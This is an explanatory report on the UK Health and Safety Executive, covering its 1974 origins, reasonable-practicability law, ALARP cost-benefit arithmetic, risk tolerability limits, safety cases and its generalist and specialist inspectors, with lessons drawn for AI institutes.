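# The UK Health and Safety Executive: specialist inspectors, an in-house laboratory and enforcement powers, and what they suggest for AI institutes

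## How HSE came to be and what it was meant to fix

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. It opened on 1 January 1975 under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Its inspectors visit factories, building sites, farms, hospitals, chemical plants and offshore oil platforms. They can order a firm to stop a dangerous activity, and HSE can prosecute firms that break the law. HSE also employs engineers, doctors and scientists and runs its own laboratory at Buxton in Derbyshire. HSE's *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) puts its staff at 2,986 full-time equivalents and its spending at £310 million. That year HSE carried out over 13,200 inspections, issued more than 4,400 notices (written orders to put something right or to stop) and completed 246 prosecutions, with a conviction rate of 96%.

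HSE therefore combines technical expertise with legal powers, which is why it interests people who design AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute have technical staff but little or no power to compel companies to do anything. HSE has had both since it was founded, although its creators mainly wanted to fix a different problem, a century and a half of piecemeal safety law.

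A duty holder is an employer, operator or other person with a legal safety duty. An inspector is an official with statutory powers to enter a workplace, investigate it and issue orders that bind the duty holder. HSE is an arm's-length body, which means that ministers set the policy it works within but it makes its own operational decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions is its sponsor department, the ministry that funds it, appoints its board and answers for it in Parliament.

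### Seven inspectorates and nine sets of statutes

HSE replaced a system that had grown up without a plan. The first factory inspectors started work in 1833 and the first mines inspector in 1843, according to History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Inspectorates*. A separate nuclear inspectorate followed the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale. The social reformer Sidney Webb had already observed in 1910 that each new statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil" and that Parliament had never taken a general view of the subject.

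By 1970 factory inspectors worked for the Department of Employment under the Factories Act 1961. Inspectors of mines and of nuclear installations worked for the Department of Trade and Industry, under different Acts. Explosives inspectors worked for the Home Office and enforced an Act of 1875. The Alkali and Clean Air Inspectorate, which controlled what certain works released into the air, belonged to the Department of the Environment and enforced an Act of 1906. Separate inspectors covered agriculture and radioactive substances, and local authorities inspected most shops and offices.

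The committee that condemned this system also gave the fullest account of how badly its parts fitted together. Barbara Castle, the Employment Secretary, appointed the committee in May 1970, after an attempt to redraft the Factories Act had stalled. Lord Robens, a former Labour minister who ran the National Coal Board, chaired it. He was a contentious choice because one of the Board's colliery tips had slid onto the village of Aberfan in 1966, killing 144 people, and the official tribunal had strongly criticised him. The committee reported in July 1972, and lawyers abroad still use its report. Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, sent the full text to a Queensland parliamentary inquiry into wage theft, as a precedent for keeping criminal penalties for the worst offenders.

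The Robens committee counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. In England alone, five departments and seven inspectorates shared the work. A chemical works might be subject to four Acts and several inspectorates, while hospitals, schools and airports were covered by none. The committee's report gives the Department of Employment's estimate that about five million people worked in places with no statutory protection. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015), a history of the committee's thinking, gives a later official figure of eight million, almost a third of the workforce.

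One case in the report is Dudgeons Wharf, where contractors were demolishing empty tanks that had held myrcene oil. When asked for advice, the fire brigade decided that the site was probably a factory and so a matter for the Factory Inspectorate. The factory inspector who came was unsure whether the Factories Act or the construction regulations applied, and asked his superior. The question was still unresolved two weeks later, when the site exploded. The committee complained that officials had spent the time on which law applied, when the urgent question was which experts could best advise on the tanks. It did not claim that the legal uncertainty had caused the explosion.

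The committee also pointed out that dust, electrical faults, noise and flammable substances cause harm in factories, farms and mines, so every inspectorate needed some mechanical, chemical and electrical engineers. Each tried to supply its own, and the committee found little sign that they worked together or shared what they knew. This was an argument for pooling technical expertise, and it is more relevant to the design of an AI institute than the better-known complaint about red tape.

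### The diagnosis

The committee nonetheless complained first about red tape. It said there was too much law, and that much of it was obsolete or unreadable. Regulations from 1903 on cutting files by hand were still in force, as were some from 1921 on a lead-making process that nobody used any more. A new regulation under the two main Acts took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and one took fifteen (Ashton, 2022, *Reflections on Robens*).

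The rules also did not cover most accidents. They dealt mainly with physical conditions such as machine guards, lighting and ventilation. About four-fifths of reported factory accidents came from ordinary causes such as lifting, falling and misusing hand tools, and perhaps one in six of those involved a breach of a specific regulation. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. They attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches, and thought that extra regulations would not have prevented the rest. The inspectors were judging the limits of their own rules, so the finding deserves some caution, but it does not seem to support adding more rules of the same kind.

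The committee's most disputed conclusion from this was that apathy was the main single cause of accidents at work. It argued that detailed rules led employers and workers to see safety as something outsiders imposed and policed, and that the more rules the state wrote, the less responsibility people took for the risks they created. It proposed "a more effectively self-regulating system", in which firms would assess and manage their own hazards and the state would concentrate on the serious ones.

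The committee had little evidence for apathy, since it measured nothing and based the claim on its two years of deliberation. It had stronger evidence for its related claim that the old approach had reached a plateau. Deaths in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the 1960s figures for all deaths at work showed no clear trend. Reported accidents had risen sharply, by almost a third in 1964 alone. Part of that rise may have come from better reporting, because Sirrs describes a 1962 government survey which found that employers had notified fewer than 60% of the accidents they should have.

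Few people disputed the general picture. One speaker in the Commons debate complained that anybody with a fortnight's experience of a steelworks could have told the committee the same thing in ten minutes (Hansard, 1973).

### The 1974 settlement

Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act in July 1974 with support from both main parties. Its core is a short list of general duties rather than rules for particular trades. Employers must protect their workers and any members of the public whom their work puts at risk. The Act also places duties on workers, the self-employed, and those who make or supply equipment and substances for use at work. *Reflections on Robens*, by Myers and other former HSE staff (2022), explains that the drafters took the duty of care that judges had developed in common-law compensation cases and made it part of criminal law. The main duties apply only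 "so far as is reasonably practicable", a qualification that Ashton says had to be accepted to get them. The Act covered almost every workplace, but not private domestic service.

The harder fight was over who would run the new system. The committee had asked for a single national authority with its own budget, inspectors and adequate research capacity. It had also warned that ordinary consultation between departments would defeat the plan. Michael Foot, the Employment Secretary who took the bill through Parliament, called the creation of HSE "a first-class Whitehall row". The Ministry of Agriculture kept its inspectors out of HSE for two years. The Department of the Environment gave up the alkali inspectorate only after Foot's predecessor, William Whitelaw, summoned its Secretary of State and told him to give way.

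The Act created two bodies. The Health and Safety Commission made policy, proposed regulations and approved codes of practice. Ministers consulted employers' organisations on three of its seats and trade unions on another three, and also consulted local government on appointments. The Health and Safety Executive enforced the law and advised the commission. Jenny Bacon, who led the team that prepared the bill and later ran HSE, told Ashton that the two were split so that inspectors could remain civil servants, whom ministers would trust with far more discretion over very strong powers. The Act also barred the commission from directing enforcement in any individual case, so that no employers' or union nominee could steer a prosecution.

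HSE started with the factory, mines, explosives, nuclear and alkali inspectorates and three government laboratories. The laboratories merged into a research division that same year, according to Baillie's *Harnessing science to improve safety*. Factory inspectors were by far the largest group, making up 660 of the 922 inspectors in April 1975, compared with 125 for mines, 89 for nuclear installations, 38 for alkali works and 10 for explosives (Hansard, 1980).

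The inspectorates brought into HSE did not become one service. The Robens committee had wanted them thoroughly integrated at every level, but the commission's first chairman told MPs in 1982 that a unified inspectorate was neither necessary nor desirable. The factory, agriculture and quarries inspectorates came together only in the late 1980s, and the nuclear and railway inspectorates stayed separate for as long as they were in HSE. For its first decade or so, HSE was closer to a federation under one law than to the single body the committee had envisaged. But it did put the specialists under one employer, which made it possible to pool them later.

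The Commons Select Committee on Regulatory Reform reported that by 2008 the commission and the executive themselves considered the two-body arrangement outdated and confusing, and thought that outsiders had too little say in how HSE ran. *The Legislative Reform (Health and Safety Executive) Order 2008* merged them under the HSE name on 1 April 2008, with a board of seven to eleven members from outside the organisation. Employers and unions kept their three seats each. The ban on directing individual enforcement decisions carried over to the new board and was extended to the Secretary of State.

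### The case against Robens, and the reply

The committee believed that employers and workers had "a greater natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters, and that there was no legitimate scope for bargaining over it. The campaigner Patrick Kinnersly called this "a dangerous myth" in 1973. A guard that slows a machine reduces the employer's output but may save the worker's hand. If their interests diverge in that way, a system that relies on goodwill will fail in the firms where people get hurt, and the remedy is more enforcement.

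The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, made that case to the committee. It wanted more inspectors and higher fines. It also wanted to keep specific rules, because inspectors can prove a breach of a specific rule more easily than a breach of a general duty. There was little enforcement to judge by. In 1970 factory inspectors made some 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine was £40. Sirrs found in the archives that the committee quickly dismissed the TUC's argument. It accepted without scrutiny the Factory Inspectorate's view that more prosecution would do harm.

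The history of safety committees also supports the critics. From 1956 the government urged firms to set up joint committees of managers and workers, but by 1964 the number in the largest firms had fallen. In 1966 ministers threatened to legislate, and within three years the total number of committees rose from 5,826 to 9,847. Firms had needed the threat of legislation to make the voluntary effort that Robens admired. Parliament seems to have accepted this, since from 1977 recognised unions had a legal right to appoint safety representatives, which Robens's committee had declined to recommend.

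The Robens committee wrote that it was "not advocating a slacker approach" to enforcement. No government could station an inspector in every workplace, and a prosecution punishes a past event but does not necessarily fix its cause. The committee therefore proposed that inspectors should issue binding notices on their own authority, to remedy a fault or to stop work, and that courts should impose much higher fines in flagrant cases. This part of the plan worked. Under the old law an inspector had to seek a court order, and Myers recalls that inspectors obtained only a handful a year. Inspectors came to issue thousands of notices, and few duty holders appealed.

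The committee was right about the tools of enforcement but too hopeful about what firms would do unprompted. Notices also need inspectors to issue them, a point later critics have pressed. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte argue that the model collapses if one partner fails, for instance if budget cuts leave HSE unable to enforce the law. Brodie (2025), in a review of the book *Work and Health*, is convinced by its account of a state unwilling to protect workers adequately. By contrast, the UK government's *Reclaiming health* (2011), an independent review by the risk scholar Ragnar Löfstedt, found no case for radically altering the law.

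Deaths at work fell from 651 in 1974 to 138 in 2023/24, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE at 50* (2025). This fall alone doesn't show how much HSE reduced deaths, because manufacturing shrank over those years and the death rate in factories had already dropped by about three-quarters before Robens reported.

### What entered and left HSE, 1975 to 2026

After 1975, ministers moved more inspectorates into HSE and several out. The alkali inspectorate was the first to leave, joining a new pollution inspectorate in 1987. The most recent was the Building Safety Regulator, which HSE had built up after the Grenfell Tower fire and which left on 27 January 2026. Most of the dates below come from Myers; those for railways and nuclear security come from History of Occupational Safety and Health.

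| Body or function | Entered HSE | Left HSE |
|---|---|---|
| Factory inspectorate | 1975 | – |
| Mines and quarries inspectorate | 1975 | – |
| Explosives inspectorate | 1975 | – |
| Alkali and clean air inspectorate | 1975 | 1987 |
| Nuclear installations inspectorate | 1975 | 2014 |
| Agricultural inspectorate | 1977 | – |
| Gas safety | 1984 | – |
| Railway inspectorate | 1990 | 2006 |
| Offshore oil and gas safety | 1991 | – |
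| Civil nuclear security and safeguards | 2007 | 2014 |
| Building Safety Regulator | Created inside HSE | 2026 |

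## How goal-setting law works: reasonable practicability and the safety case

The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974 cover hazards as different as tractors and nuclear reactors. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare at work of all its employees. This duty includes safe machinery, safe ways of working, training and supervision. Section 3 requires the employer, again so far as is reasonably practicable, to run the business so that it does not expose contractors, customers, neighbours or other outsiders to risk.

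Neither section specifies the height of a guard rail or the pressure in a boiler. This is goal-setting law, which states the result and leaves the duty holder to choose and justify the means. These duties are also broad. In the early 1990s HSE prosecuted the Science Museum in London because its cooling towers contained bacteria that can cause legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger, so prosecutors did not have to show that the bacteria had reached anyone in the street. HSE accepts this reading in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), its account of how it makes decisions, but expects duty holders to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm.

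### The test and the arithmetic

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the 1974 Act. It was already in mining law when part of an unsupported underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

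HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, still starts from that judgment. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE treats it as meaning the same as the Act's longer phrase. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis a firm adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under *Edwards* the firm must adopt the measure even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and may refuse only when the excess becomes gross. A draft from the pipeline operators' association, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), puts HSE's view as a formula. The duty holder may leave a measure out only if:

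cost of the measure > disproportion factor × value of the risk removed

The disproportion factor is a number above 1 that rises with the risk. If the measure prevents deaths, the value of the risk removed is the cut in each person's yearly chance of dying, multiplied by the number of people, the number of years and the value of preventing one death.

Suppose a new ventilation system would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for each of 20 workers over 25 years. It would prevent 20 × 25 ÷ 10,000 = 0.05 expected deaths. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost to society of one fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is a monetary estimate of the loss of life itself, and the rest is lost output, medical care and administration. Removing the risk is therefore worth £113,200. With a factor of 3, the employer must install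 the system if it costs £339,600 or less.

That figure gives the same value to a death prevented in year 25 as to one prevented now. HSE advises its inspectors to discount health and safety benefits by an effective 1.5% a year. This is lower than the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5% because HSE assumes that people value safety about 2% more each year as they grow richer. Discounting lowers the employer's ceiling to about £286,000. Any savings the firm makes, such as on plant it no longer has to replace, are subtracted from the cost of the measure.

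HSE's published values also show why the law cannot leave this calculation to the employer's self-interest. The employer bears only £111,200 of the £2,264,000, so a firm that counted only its own losses would spend no more than £5,560 on the ventilation system.

The factor of 3 has much weaker support than the rest of the arithmetic. It comes from HSE's evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, 2 for members of the public at low risk and 10 for those at high risk. Its nuclear and chemical specialists adopted these as rules of thumb. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, and that it has no algorithm of its own for deciding this.

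The risk estimate can be even weaker. If the ventilation engineers are wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the undiscounted ceiling could be anywhere from £34,000 to £3.4 million. HSE expects firms to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, particularly when they want to use the calculation to argue against spending money. It does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument for leaving a measure out, or as a reason to fall below established good practice.

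HSE teaches new staff that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously proportionate, but its example leaves out how likely the explosion is. At HSE's current values, those deaths would cost society about £340 million. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the law would require the spending only if it reduced the chance of the explosion by at least 1 in 3,400. The spending would meet that test for many industrial hazards, but nobody can tell without an estimate of the explosion's probability.

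In a 2011 Supreme Court case, a civil claim about hearing loss among factory workers, the leading judgment also criticised the test, calling gross disproportion an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). The claim arose under the older Factories Act, and HSE has kept the test in its guidance. A 2025 review proposed replacing the test in nuclear regulation, and the government responded in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) that it would define the term in law for nuclear employers.

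### Limits on what anyone may tolerate

The *Edwards* calculation sets no upper limit on risk, so a firm could use it to justify exposing workers to almost any risk if safety measures cost enough. The inspector who ran the Sizewell B inquiry asked HSE what level of risk it considered tolerable. HSE replied in 1988 with *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, which it revised in 1992. *Reducing risks, protecting people* then extended the same framework to every hazard that HSE regulates.

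The framework divides risks into three regions. If an activity's risk is in the unacceptable region, HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. In the tolerable region, people accept the risk in return for jobs, electricity or other benefits, on condition that the operator assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are comparable to those people ignore in daily life. The operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution, but HSE does not usually press for more.

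| Boundary | Who or what it covers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | A worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Unacceptable above | A member of the public's risk of death | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | Anyone's risk of death | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Intolerable above | One accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |

HSE built this framework from three simpler rules, each of which it thought inadequate alone. A fixed limit protects everyone equally, but regulators may base it on unrealistic worst cases. A comparison of costs and benefits avoids waste but sets no upper limit on risk. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology ignores cost, and HSE points out that it would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. The fixed limit governs the framework's top region,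 the comparison of costs and benefits dominates the lower two, and technical good practice applies in all three.

HSE based its limit for large accidents on a decision about Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where it had studied the refineries and gas stores in the 1970s and 1980s. After improvements to the sites, ministers decided that the remaining risk to residents was just tolerable. The 1 in 5,000 figure therefore owes more to a political judgement about one island than to any theory of acceptable risk, and HSE warns against applying it to dams or sports stadiums.

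HSE concedes that the individual limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and fishing, excluding sea fishing, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. Both are far below the limit for workers, although an industry average can hide a small group at much higher risk. Public feeling often matters more than the size of the risk. Gas in the home killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, a risk in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants had little choice about the danger.

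People also use the numbers in ways that HSE did not intend. HSE called them guidelines for its own decisions, to be read with common sense. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, engineers at a risk consultancy) argues that industry misapplies them. A project team that treats 1 in 1,000,000 as a pass mark may stop looking for precautions once it reaches that figure, which the law does not allow. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and moving the tolerability framework to new web pages, but did not intend to change its principles.

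### Codes of practice and the small employer

A builder using a ladder does not do these calculations. In the great majority of cases, HSE's inspectors decide whether a risk is ALARP by comparing what the firm does with good practice, meaning the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law. HSE settles these standards in discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and safety professionals. A firm may use a different method if it can show that it controls the risk at least as well.

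The most formal statements of good practice are approved codes of practice, which HSE can approve under section 16 of the Act with the consent of the Secretary of State. Under section 17, breaking a code is not itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that the accused did not follow a relevant part of one, the court must find against them on that point unless satisfied that they complied with the law in some other way. HSE also treats specific regulations and government guidance as authoritative, and considers published technical standards and guidance from trade bodies.

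The rules on hazardous substances show how a general goal becomes a set of instructions. An employer must first try to avoid using the substance or replace it with a safer one. If that is not reasonably practicable, the employer must control exposure, for example by enclosing the process or extracting the fumes. Masks and gloves are a last resort. An inspector who finds a workshop handing out masks beside an open vat of solvent can see that something is wrong without calculating anyone's risk of death.

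HSE also tells its inspectors what they may not demand. If a few leading companies adopt a stricter control, inspectors cannot impose it on everyone else until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice. Owners of old plant may not have to bring it up to modern standards if the cost would be grossly disproportionate, although they may have to upgrade part of it. There may be no good practice for new technology. Inspectors then apply whatever existing practice fits, ask what more the firm could do, and go back to weighing risk against sacrifice.

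Small firms have long complained that this leaves them unsure what the law requires. The owner of a small garage might prefer a list, since the garage may not be able to employ people to interpret "reasonably practicable" as a large chemical company can. HSE accepts that the flexibility has drawbacks, and it does not expect the average duty holder to read its ALARP pages. Codes and plain guidance are meant to explain the duties instead. They help, but they also bring back some of what Robens wanted to remove, because a cautious employer will treat guidance as if it were law. The nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), published a policy in 2026 to remind people that good practice is a regulatory concept not prescribed by statute, as Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

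### Who has to prove it

A breach of section 2 or 3 is a crime, and in criminal cases the prosecution must normally prove everything. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* instead requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's case note *Defence of reasonable practicability*, the prosecution need only prove that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury. It does not have to identify which precaution the employer failed to take.

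In February 1975, within weeks of HSE's opening, an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof back to the prosecution. According to Hansard, Harold Walker, the employment minister, refused, saying that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty. The argument has some force, because the employer has the accounts, the maintenance records and the engineers. An employer who has never thought about the risk will also struggle to produce a convincing calculation afterwards.

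Defendants later argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. One Crown Court judge agreed in part and ruled that the accused need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, according to *Health and safety prosecutions*, a briefing by the law firm CMS. *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, also by CMS, explains that the Court of Appeal rejected this view in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in December 2002. The court upheld the full burden of proof on the accused, partly because the employer knows the facts and partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. Parliament made prison available for most of these offences in 2008, so the second reason is now much weaker.

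The European Commission, by contrast, challenged the law as too lenient. A 1989 European directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect of work, and excuses them only for unusual, unforeseeable or exceptional events. The Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" gave British employers an extra excuse based on cost. In June 2007 the EU Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not oblige member states to impose liability without fault, and that the Commission had failed to show that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. The wording stayed in place, but the court did not endorse any particular formula for weighing cost against risk.

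### What a safety case adds

Under the general duties alone, an employer can start work without anyone's permission, and an inspector may not arrive for years. That is too little oversight for sites where the first serious mistake could kill a hundred people, so their operators must write a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that they have identified and controlled their major hazards. Offshore operators have had to do this since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, and researchers have proposed safety cases for advanced AI.

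The operator of a site that stores liquefied petroleum gas, for example, first describes the tanks, pipework, surroundings and people who could be hurt. It then works out how gas might escape, for instance through a corroded pipe, an overfilled tank or a collision with a lorry. It estimates how often each could happen and how far a fire or explosion would reach. For each type of escape, it sets out the barriers, such as alarms, automatic valves and water sprays, with evidence that they work.

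The operator must then explain why it has not done more. It lists further precautions, such as burying the tanks or holding less gas, and either adopts each one or shows that its cost would be grossly disproportionate. The remaining parts cover management: who maintains the valves, how the operator trains staff and controls changes, and what happens in an emergency. The document must describe the site as it is, so the operator must revise it when the plant changes. Offshore and chemical operators must also review theirs at least every five years.

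An assessor reading a safety case has to judge the operator's argument, whereas an inspector with a rulebook could just check the thickness of a tank wall. The list of hazards may be incomplete, the failure rates may come from a different kind of valve, or the operator may be counting on workers to react faster than people can. The assessor can question the operator, ask for more evidence or refuse to accept the case. Inspectors then visit to see whether the site matches the document. Acceptance does not certify that the site is safe, and the operator remains responsible if it is not.

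Many of these industries come under permissioning, which means an activity may not start or continue unless the regulator has licensed it or accepted its safety case. The regulator's exact power varies by industry.

| Industry | Document | Regulator's role |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil and gas | Safety case | An installation may not operate until the regulator, of which HSE is part, accepts it |
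| Gas networks | Safety case | A company may not transport gas until HSE accepts it |
| Chemical sites holding the largest quantities | Safety report | HSE and the environment agencies assess it; a new site must wait for their conclusions, and they must ban operation if precautions are seriously deficient |
| Nuclear sites | Safety case under a site licence | ONR assesses it and can withhold permission for key steps |
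| Occupied high-rise housing in England | Safety case report | The Building Safety Regulator examines it when assessing the building |

### When the document replaces the thinking

The most damaging criticism of safety cases followed an aircraft accident outside HSE's remit. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had recently prepared a safety case for it for the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, and concluded that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

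Haddon-Cave traced the failure to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Preparing the safety case therefore became a search for paperwork to confirm that assumption. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer when it handed the work over. The company hired as independent adviser failed to check the work properly. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were too long, consultants wrote them in obscure language, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had too little say.

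The Nimrod case is strong evidence that an organisation can produce a safety case without learning anything from it. It is weaker evidence against HSE's system, because the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and accepted the safety case, so no outside regulator could refuse it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short, easy to understand and written in-house. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming at the outset that the aircraft was safe.

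Outside regulation has not eliminated excessive paperwork, however. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the economist John Fingleton made a similar complaint about the nuclear industry, which has a powerful and independent regulator. Fingleton wanted the safety case to become a document for duty holders' own use again, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval", as quoted by Nuclear Engineering International. A regulator can contribute to the problem, since an operator who fears rejection has a reason to make the safety case longer. ONR responded by rewriting part of its guidance, according to *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

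Shorter safety cases would be easier to use, but somebody still has to judge whether they are right. The operator knows the plant better than any visitor and chooses what to include. An assessor can spot a missing hazard only by knowing how similar plants have failed, and can challenge a failure rate only by knowing where such numbers come from. Written guidance helps inspectors to be consistent. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, for example, takes them through the judgement they have to make, but it cannot supply the engineering knowledge they need to make it. A regulator short of experienced engineers and scientists will either approve arguments it cannot test or keep operators waiting while it looks for someone who can test them.

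## How generalist and specialist inspectors divide the work

HSE employs two kinds of inspector because a refinery needs visits from a chemical engineer, while a bakery or a building site rarely does. Its generalists, called regulatory inspectors, know the law and the common hazards and visit workplaces of every sort. Its specialists are engineers, scientists and health professionals, most of whom had a career in their discipline before they joined. Both kinds have legal powers, so a specialist can issue orders as well as advise colleagues.

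In 2022 most generalists worked in a Field Operations Division or a Construction Division, where they both inspected and investigated, according to *HSE under pressure* (2023), a report by the inspectors' trade union, Prospect. HSE reorganised them by function in 2024/25, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). By 2026 inspectors worked mainly in five divisions. The descriptions below come from HSE's job advertisements, including *Trainee Inspector of Health and Safety (Band 4/HEO)* and *Offshore Process Engineering*.

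| Division | Main work |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Planned visits, and concerns that workers or the public raise |
| Investigation | Accidents, dangerous occurrences and work-related illness |
| Chemicals, Explosives and Microbiological Hazards | Onshore sites with major hazards, and all chemical manufacturing |
| Energy | Offshore oil and gas, pipelines, mines, diving and renewables |
| Specialist | Technical advice to other inspectors, and inspections in its own fields |

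Process safety specialists study how a chemical plant could leak, burn or explode. Mechanical engineers examine pressure vessels and machinery, electrical engineers examine wiring and control systems, and structural engineers examine scaffolding and other temporary works. Occupational hygienists measure what workers breathe in or touch. Human factors specialists assess whether people can realistically do the tasks that safety depends on. Doctors and occupational health inspectors deal with disease.

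A leak on Shell's Brent Charlie platform, described in board papers from HSE (2026), shows what specialists add. About 200 kg of gas and 1,550 kg of oil escaped into one of the platform's concrete legs. HSE's specialists and scientists found that Shell had installed a temporary piece of pipe there seven years earlier and never removed it. The pipe was carbon steel, which was likely to corrode, and Shell's inspections had missed both the pipe and the corrosion. The fans that should have cleared the gas failed to start because they had been poorly maintained. A generalist could have established that a pipe had failed, but probably not that the choice of steel, the inspections and the fans had each contributed.

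### Recruitment, training and warrants

A trainee generalist needs a degree in any subject and a driving licence, but no experience of health and safety. In 2026 applicants took online tests of judgement and strengths, wrote a personal statement, completed a digital exercise, and then gave a presentation on a case study at an interview.

HSE's *Regulators' Training Programme* (2021) describes a postgraduate diploma that takes up to three years. The first unit, on law and enforcement, lasts about 12 months. Trainees learn to draft notices, take statements and interview suspects, then sit an assessment of seven tasks over a day and a half. The next unit covers hazards to health and safety, partly through workshops at the Buxton laboratory, and trainees write two 6,000-word assignments about real visits. HSE wants them to recognise matters of serious concern in a wide range of industries, which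 is how a generalist knows when to call a specialist. Trainees have two attempts at each assessment, and passing the diploma is a condition of employment. HSE now runs a Regulatory Learning Academy, so some of these details may have changed.

Specialists already have the technical knowledge when they join, so they mainly have to learn the law. They take a separate course of online study, tutorials and workshops, which also ends in a legal assessment. HSE's *HM Specialist Inspector*, an advertisement for process safety specialists, asks part-time recruits to be flexible about their hours for two years because of training.

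HSE appoints each inspector under section 19 of the 1974 Act and issues a warrant stating which laws that person may enforce. Inspectors work under supervision until HSE considers them competent to use their powers. HSE can also issue warrants to outsiders. For example, wildlife advisers at Natural England, the government's conservation agency, hold warrants limited to the biocide and pesticide laws they need to investigate wildlife incidents.

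| Grade | Usual route in | What the inspector may do | Advertised pay, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee inspector | Any degree | Act alone on routine enforcement after passing the legal assessment | £38,005–£41,065 |
| Qualified inspector | Up to three years' training | Run a caseload and lead teams that include specialists | – |
| Specialist inspector | Technical qualifications and industry experience | Inspect alone or in a team, and give expert evidence in court | £52,563–£77,003, depending on discipline |
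| Principal inspector | Promotion | Lead a team and allocate investigations | – |

Inspectors no longer decide alone whether to prosecute. HSE passed that decision to its own lawyers in 2022, according to *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025), a report by HMCPSI, the official inspectorate of prosecutors.

### From target to closing letter

HSE chooses most of its visits by industry, looking for serious hazards and poor records. It carried out 14,927 planned inspections in 2025/26, against a target of 14,000, and 11,764 of them covered risks to health such as noise and dust (HSE, 2026). Other visits follow an accident, a complaint or an earlier notice.

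In January 2026 HSE began a series of visits to large bakeries, because flour dust is one of the most common causes of occupational asthma in Great Britain. An inspector may arrive unannounced. After showing the warrant card and explaining the purpose of the visit, the inspector follows the flour through the building, from where workers tip it out of sacks to the mixers and where they clean the floor. The inspector checks whether workers sweep up dust with a dry brush, which throws it back into the air, whether the extraction system works, and whether a competent person has examined it in the past 14 months, as the law requires. The inspector also asks workers about their breathing and asks the manager for the workers' health check records.

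If the inspector doubts that the controls are good enough, an occupational hygienist can sample the air and compare the result with the legal limit for flour dust, 10 milligrams per cubic metre averaged over eight hours. Most bakeries don't need this test, because the inspector can see whether the employer follows good practice.

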